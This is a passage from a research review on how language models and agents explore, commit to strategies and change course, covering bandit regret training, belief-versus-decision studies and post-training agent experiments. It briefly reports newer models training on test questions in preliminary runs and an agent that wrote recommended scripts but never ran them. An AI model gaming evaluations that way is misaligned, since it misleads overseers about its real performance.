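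This kind of training only makes sense if something learned in one episode remains true in the next. If the key moves to a random room each episode, searching for it in the first won't help in the second, and the reward would favour treating every episode separately.

### Using regret as the training signal

Since regret is the usual measure of success in bandits, another option is to train on it directly. The score for an arm's true quality in *When Greedy Wins* does this for each choice:

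$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\mu(a_t) - \mu_{\min}}{\mu^{*} - \mu_{\min}}$$

Here $\mu(a_t)$ is the chosen arm's true average reward, and $\mu^{*}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average rewards among the arms. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-arm task, the best arm always scores 1 and the others always score 0. A good choice therefore gets credit even when it yields no reward. The prompt still contains only the rewards actually received, so the model has to learn from the same noisy record as before.

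This removes luck from the reward for each choice, but training still has to count the rewards from later trials, because the arm with the highest expected quality right now is often a familiar one. The designer also has to know every arm's average, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible in a real task. In the table above, training this way had only a small advantage over training on actual rewards, with the best arm chosen in 81% of trials instead of 80%.

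Other researchers put the regret of a whole run into the training objective. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, study an objective of the form

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{Regret}_\phi)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights and $h$ is a function such as the square. Squaring makes rare disasters expensive. A chooser with a regret of 10 in every run has the same average regret as one with 0 in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth, but its average squared regret is 100 instead of 1,000. An objective of this kind could discourage the occasional failures that average reward hides.

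Park and Ozdaglar analyse a network with a single attention layer, far simpler than a language model. They prove that the training gradient is zero when the network implements a known algorithm that makes an option more probable the smaller its total past losses are. Training could therefore end at that point, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. The network also receives the loss for every option on each round, so it doesn't need to explore. Park and Ozdaglar report that an earlier study by Park and colleagues found that regret-based training helped language models adapt in single-agent tasks.

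### Better beliefs without better decisions

Schmied and colleagues used the same answer to measure both what a model knew and what it did. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained the two separately. (They are not the Sun and colleagues who put language models inside bandit algorithms.) In each problem, the model reads some evidence about an event and either estimates its probability or makes a decision with known costs.

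They split the extra loss from a bad decision into two parts. Suppose the true probability of hail is 0.3, a false alarm has a loss of 2, and a missed storm has a loss of 8. The expected loss is $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ with a warning and $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ without one, so the model should issue a warning. If it reports a probability of 0.1 and issues no warning, its action fits its reported belief, and the extra loss of 1 is belief loss. If it reports 0.3 and still issues no warning, the same extra loss comes from failing to act on the belief. This second part can be negative, for instance if the model reports 0.1 but issues a warning.

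The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in four ways on each of three tasks: tables of artificial data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. They then tested its decisions in two formats. In one, the model decided in a separate conversation. In the other, it first stated a probability and then decided with that number still in the prompt. The table shows how training changed the results for weather. The researchers scaled losses so that 1 is the largest possible, and negative numbers are improvements.

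| Trained on | Belief loss | Total regret, decision asked separately | Total regret, belief stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Half beliefs, half decisions | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Belief, then a matching decision | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on beliefs alone greatly improved the decisions implied by the model's estimates. Only about a fifth of that improvement carried over when the model made decisions separately, but nearly 90% did when it stated its estimate first. The model had learned to draw better conclusions from the evidence, but not to use them every time it acted. The gap was smaller for clinical notes, where about a third of the improvement carried over to separate decisions, and for the tables, where about two-thirds did.

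On the weather task, training on decisions alone gave the largest improvement in decisions the model made without first stating a belief, but it hardly changed the model's beliefs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Its gains were smaller when it had to state a belief first, partly because the untrained model already decided better in that format.

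Mixing the two kinds of training examples worked well in both formats. Training the model to match its decision to a stated belief helped mainly when that belief was in the prompt. Results were broadly similar for Llama 3.1 8B. On the artificial data, the improvements also carried over to costs absent from training.

The model in this study got all its evidence at once and didn't see the results of its decisions, so the study doesn't test exploration. It does weaken a common inference from bandit choices. A model that stays with an arm after several losses may look like a slow learner when researchers fit a learning rule to its choices, but it might have lowered its estimate of that arm without using the new estimate to choose. An experimenter could check by asking the model for each arm's estimated payoff in a separate conversation with the same history.

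Sun and colleagues also tested newer models without training them. When the prompt stated the probability, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning reliably chose the action that followed from it. Without reasoning, it did so 87% to 90% of the time. In the hardest version of the artificial task, which had five features, reasoning reduced the model's loss from failing to act on its beliefs from 0.019 to 0.005, while its belief loss stayed about the same.

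## Whether results from small tests hold in long agent tasks

A model that rarely changes arm in a bandit task might also persist with a failing plan during a day of programming. To infer the second from the first, researchers need evidence of predictive validity, meaning that a test score predicts later performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes predictive validity from convergent validity, which is agreement between tests of similar abilities, and from discriminant validity, which requires that a test doesn't track unrelated abilities.

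Short tests of exploration have a mixed record in people. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* found very little convergent validity among behavioural measures of exploration. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, exploration parameters from bandit tasks correlated with questionnaires at 0.18 at most, while bandit measures correlated with memory capacity at up to 0.35. Similarly, a language model's bandit score might predict its success in long tasks just because more capable models do better at both.

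### What a long task adds

In the five-arm task, the model has no reason to prefer any button at the start. An agent improving software already knows the standard methods and may prefer one before its first attempt. This knowledge often helps, but it can mislead the agent, as the label "Highest" can when it is on the arm that gives the lowest reward.

Each trial also takes longer in long tasks, so agents get fewer of them. The agents in the main study below trained a model about six times in ten hours, whereas a typical bandit run has 100 choices. An agent with so few attempts has a better reason to stay with a familiar method.

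In a long agent task, a method can improve with practice because the agent fixes errors and tunes settings. A new method may do worse on its first try because it still has bugs. This differs from an ordinary bandit, where choosing an arm more often doesn't raise its average reward.

Written feedback can make up for some of this. An error message or a sample of wrong answers may show why an attempt failed, which a reward of 0 cannot. The agent still has to interpret the message correctly, and it has to think of the alternatives itself because it isn't given a list of arms.

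Finally, an agent can't undo some of its choices. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by following links between facts. The agents did worse on longer questions, mostly because first steps that looked good locally led to poor paths. Keeping several paths open delayed this problem but didn't prevent it. An agent that trains models can't recover the hours it has spent, even if it returns to a saved copy of the model.

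### Agents that train another model

The most detailed evidence on changing course comes from *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, August 2026; not the *TextBandit* group). The study examined agents that do post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. It separated an agent's strategy (the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages) from its execution (everything else, such as settings, data formats and bug fixes).

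Let $V^*$ be the best score that any strategy could reach, $V^*(s_1)$ the best score possible with the run's first strategy, and $V(\tau)$ the best score in the run. An agent that never changes strategy falls short by

$$V^* - V(\tau) = \big[V^* - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - V(\tau)\big]$$

Better execution can shrink only the second bracket. The initial choice determines the first bracket for the whole run.

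The researchers analysed records of 1,338 ten-hour runs by three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode. The agents trained a model in 900 of these runs. They changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts. The breakdown of these changes implies that they occurred in at most 55 runs, about 6% of the 900.

The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. In runs whose first strategy the researchers could identify, Claude Code started with full supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights to imitate example answers, 72% of the time. Codex CLI started with a method that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights 90% of the time. This difference appeared in all 28 combinations of benchmark and starting model. The agents chose their strategies before they had any experimental results and rarely changed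 them, even when scores stayed near zero.

The researchers could identify the data source in fewer than half of the relevant training attempts, so they probably missed some changes of source. But even among the 1,401 pairs with known sources, the source changed in only 38 (2.7%).

Lim and colleagues then ran controlled experiments with one small starting model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming problems) and AIME 2025 (30 competition maths problems). They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and with GLM-5.2, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.2. They ran each setting three times per benchmark, for ten hours each time.

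The Opus agent's average score across the benchmarks rose from 33% to 49% when it was given an experiment journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its results. Its responses to the evaluator were counted in one run per benchmark. It followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds, and the agent wrote the scripts but never launched them. The 21 rejected suggestions were mostly repeats within three runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent decisions.

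On AIME, a human reviewer changed the agent's first strategy by asking it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning, which it did competently. The agent then kept using reinforcement learning even though most later attempts scored zero, so a preference for supervised fine-tuning does not fully explain its persistence.

### What happened when researchers forked the runs

To test a change of strategy midway, Lim and colleagues restarted one completed run per benchmark from a saved point. They instructed the agent in one new branch to switch to a named strategy involving reinforcement learning, and the agent in another only to reconsider its current strategy. Both branches had the time remaining in the original run.

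| After the branch point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's original continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told which strategy to try | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

All three agents that were told to reconsider kept using supervised fine-tuning. The agents could carry out the alternative when someone named it, so they had the technical skill. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agents' difficulty was in deciding to switch.

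The gains are less certain. On HumanEval, the two branches that stayed with supervised fine-tuning ended 20 points apart, so the 10.8-point gain from switching could be luck. On AIME, both solved problems were in the guided branch, but this would happen about a quarter of the time even if the original and guided branches were equally good. The 17-point gain on GSM8K is more convincing, because both unguided branches ended near 48%.

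However, the GSM8K run was unusually poor. Three other runs with the same agent, the same help and no instruction to switch averaged 77.3%, well above the guided branch. On HumanEval, such runs averaged 62.8%, the same as the guided branch. The instruction may have improved two weak runs, but it didn't raise the agent's score above its usual level.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions can't cover the full range of behaviour, and that they used one starting model and three benchmarks. They chose the branch points and alternative strategies after the original runs had finished. The forks show that a better result was reachable, but not that the chosen strategy was best or that switching usually helps. In one recorded run, a change of algorithm lowered an external measure of quality from 0.539 to 0.478 while the training program's own measure improved.

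Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were also left out of the controlled tests. In preliminary runs, these newer models had highly variable results or contaminated their training data, for instance by training on test questions. Fable 5's best preliminary run on HumanEval reached 54%, compared with an average of 32% for Opus 4.6 without extra help. It remains unclear whether the newer models change strategy more often.

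### Why the likeness to bandits may be superficial

Like the bandit models that changed arm after only 3% to 9% of losses, these agents commit early and seldom change course. But the 2.1% includes attempts that followed an improvement, so it can't be compared directly with a loss-shift rate. To calculate a comparable rate, researchers would first have to define what counts as a loss in a task where scores rise and fall by degrees.

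In the bandit attack described earlier, the models settled on a planet after it had given a reward, while the post-training agents chose their strategy before seeing any result. The bandit models that rarely switched had to answer with a single token, but the agents had hours to reason, so a lack of reasoning can't explain both patterns.

Persistence can also be reasonable. An experienced engineer with ten hours might stay with supervised fine-tuning because it is dependable and needs few resources. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how similar an agent's internal states were at the same step of repeated runs. Much of the apparent link between this similarity and the outcome came from evidence the runs shared. They warn that early stability alone doesn't show that an agent committed too soon.

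*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that training may also cause agents to explore too little, because developers usually optimise them to finish a task in few steps. That pressure wouldn't apply to a bandit run with a fixed number of trials.

A long record of past work might also keep an agent from trying new approaches. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 open-ended tasks, including scheduling, cryptography and the design of a small image classifier. The agents were based on GPT-5.5 and a version of GPT-5.6, and single runs lasted from hours to days. Runs of the same agent on the same task levelled off at very different scores, and each run mostly kept refining similar solutions.

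Their remedy starts with four agents and keeps the best one. At two later points in the run, it makes four copies of the current agent's files, gives each copy an empty conversation, and again keeps the one that scores best. With the same total budget, this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Cai and colleagues also tested clearing the conversation and branching separately on 11 of the tasks. Clearing alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and the combination raised it to 0.71. The old conversation therefore seems to cause some of the stagnation. It can't be the whole cause, because in an example they mapped in detail, three of the four fresh copies stayed with the old approach. On one cryptography task, an uninterrupted run did better than the combined method.

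### When agents do change course

Most current models will leave a dead end if the alternative is easy to try. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave nine models questions about fictional people and organisations, along with a search tool and 12 tool calls. The conversation already contained ten steps along a trail that couldn't lead to the answer. Eight of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still found a productive trail in more than 80% of runs. Qwen3-Next did so in only 23.5%, compared with 87% after a neutral history of similar length.

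In a separate test, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the model to check it. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points but did not detectably harm Opus 5. In the dead-end test, Opus 5 lost 15 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5. Across the nine models that took both tests, the rank correlation between the two kinds of harm is about −0.39. Nine models are too few to estimate it well, but these results show no sign that a single trait of rigidity explains both.

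A dead end in a search is also easier to recognise than a poor training strategy, because a poor strategy may keep producing small gains. In *From Search to Research* (2026), agents looked for signals that predict investment returns. The higher-scoring models changed their approach when the evidence undermined it, whereas lower-scoring runs could keep adjusting the same one. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't establish that changing approach caused the higher scores.

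Sometimes a person or another agent prompts the change in approach. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that nearly doubled its main score by itself but needed a human researcher to redirect it to a new approach. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training system in which some agents run experiments, others review the evidence, and a main agent decides what to try next. Reviews changed the main agent's next action in 11 recorded episodes, two of them in the last fifth of a run.

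Between the sixth and twelfth hours, the system's average score rose by 6.4 points, compared with 1.8 for Claude Code and 4.4 for Codex using the same underlying model. Du and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the other agents were stuck. But the result may explain why the evaluator's strategic advice had no effect in the August study, where the agent that had spent hours on a strategy also decided whether to drop it.

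Agents can also notice evidence without acting on it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence behind the correct answers. Claude agents noticed it was missing but still gave answers that earned 77% of the credit. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26% of records. By contrast, when *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured models' beliefs directly, every model's beliefs moved in the right direction on average. This difference resembles the gap between beliefs and decisions in the weather task.

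An agent can switch strategies too readily. *Agon* (2026) describes an agent that accepted every criticism from a reviewer without checking it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists both rigidity and reckless changes of direction as common failures. Agents that switch too readily would score high on a test that counts only changes of strategy.

### A study that would test the link

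The long-task studies above didn't also test their agents on bandit tasks. A direct test would run the same models, with the same reasoning settings, on a fixed bandit, a reversal task and a set of long tasks. The bandit and reversal task could use their usual measures.

Each long task should have two versions that look alike at first, one in which the obvious approach stops improving and another works better, and one in which the obvious approach remains best. A good agent would switch in the first version and persist in the second, so the score should be its switching rate in the first minus its rate in the second. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar principle for coding agents, measuring both persisting too long and giving up too early. The tasks should also cover several domains, because *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes behaviour in long tasks as domain-dependent.

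The analysis would have to separate adaptation from general ability, for example with the regression

$$Y_m = a + bB_m + cR_m + dG_m + e_m$$

where $Y_m$ is model $m$'s long-task score, $B_m$ and $R_m$ are its bandit and reversal scores, $G_m$ is a measure of general capability, and $e_m$ is the remaining error. The small tests would be informative if $b$ or $c$ stayed clearly above zero with $G_m$ included. *CivWorldBench* (2026) made a comparable check and reports that scores in its simulated world tracked real forecasting ability beyond general capability.

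Ten models would be too few to test whether scores on small tests predict scores on long agent tasks. With ten, a simple correlation has to exceed 0.63 to reach the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. Noisy scores make the correlation harder to detect. If random variation between runs accounts for half of the variance in both tests, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as only 0.3. Models from one developer also tend to behave alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

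Changing the conditions for a few models would be a better test of a common cause. Researchers could clear the conversation midway through a long task while keeping the files, and replace a bandit's raw history with a summary. Both changes remove the record of repeated choices but keep the useful results. If both made the same models more likely to switch when switching was right, that would be evidence for a common cause. Researchers could also train a model on bandits and then test it on the long tasks, although bandit training has generalised only partly even to other bandits.

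The long tasks would account for most of the cost. At the prices Cai and colleagues give, their runs cost about $60 to $1,000 each. Even at $60 per run, testing 30 models five times each on both versions of six tasks would cost about $108,000.
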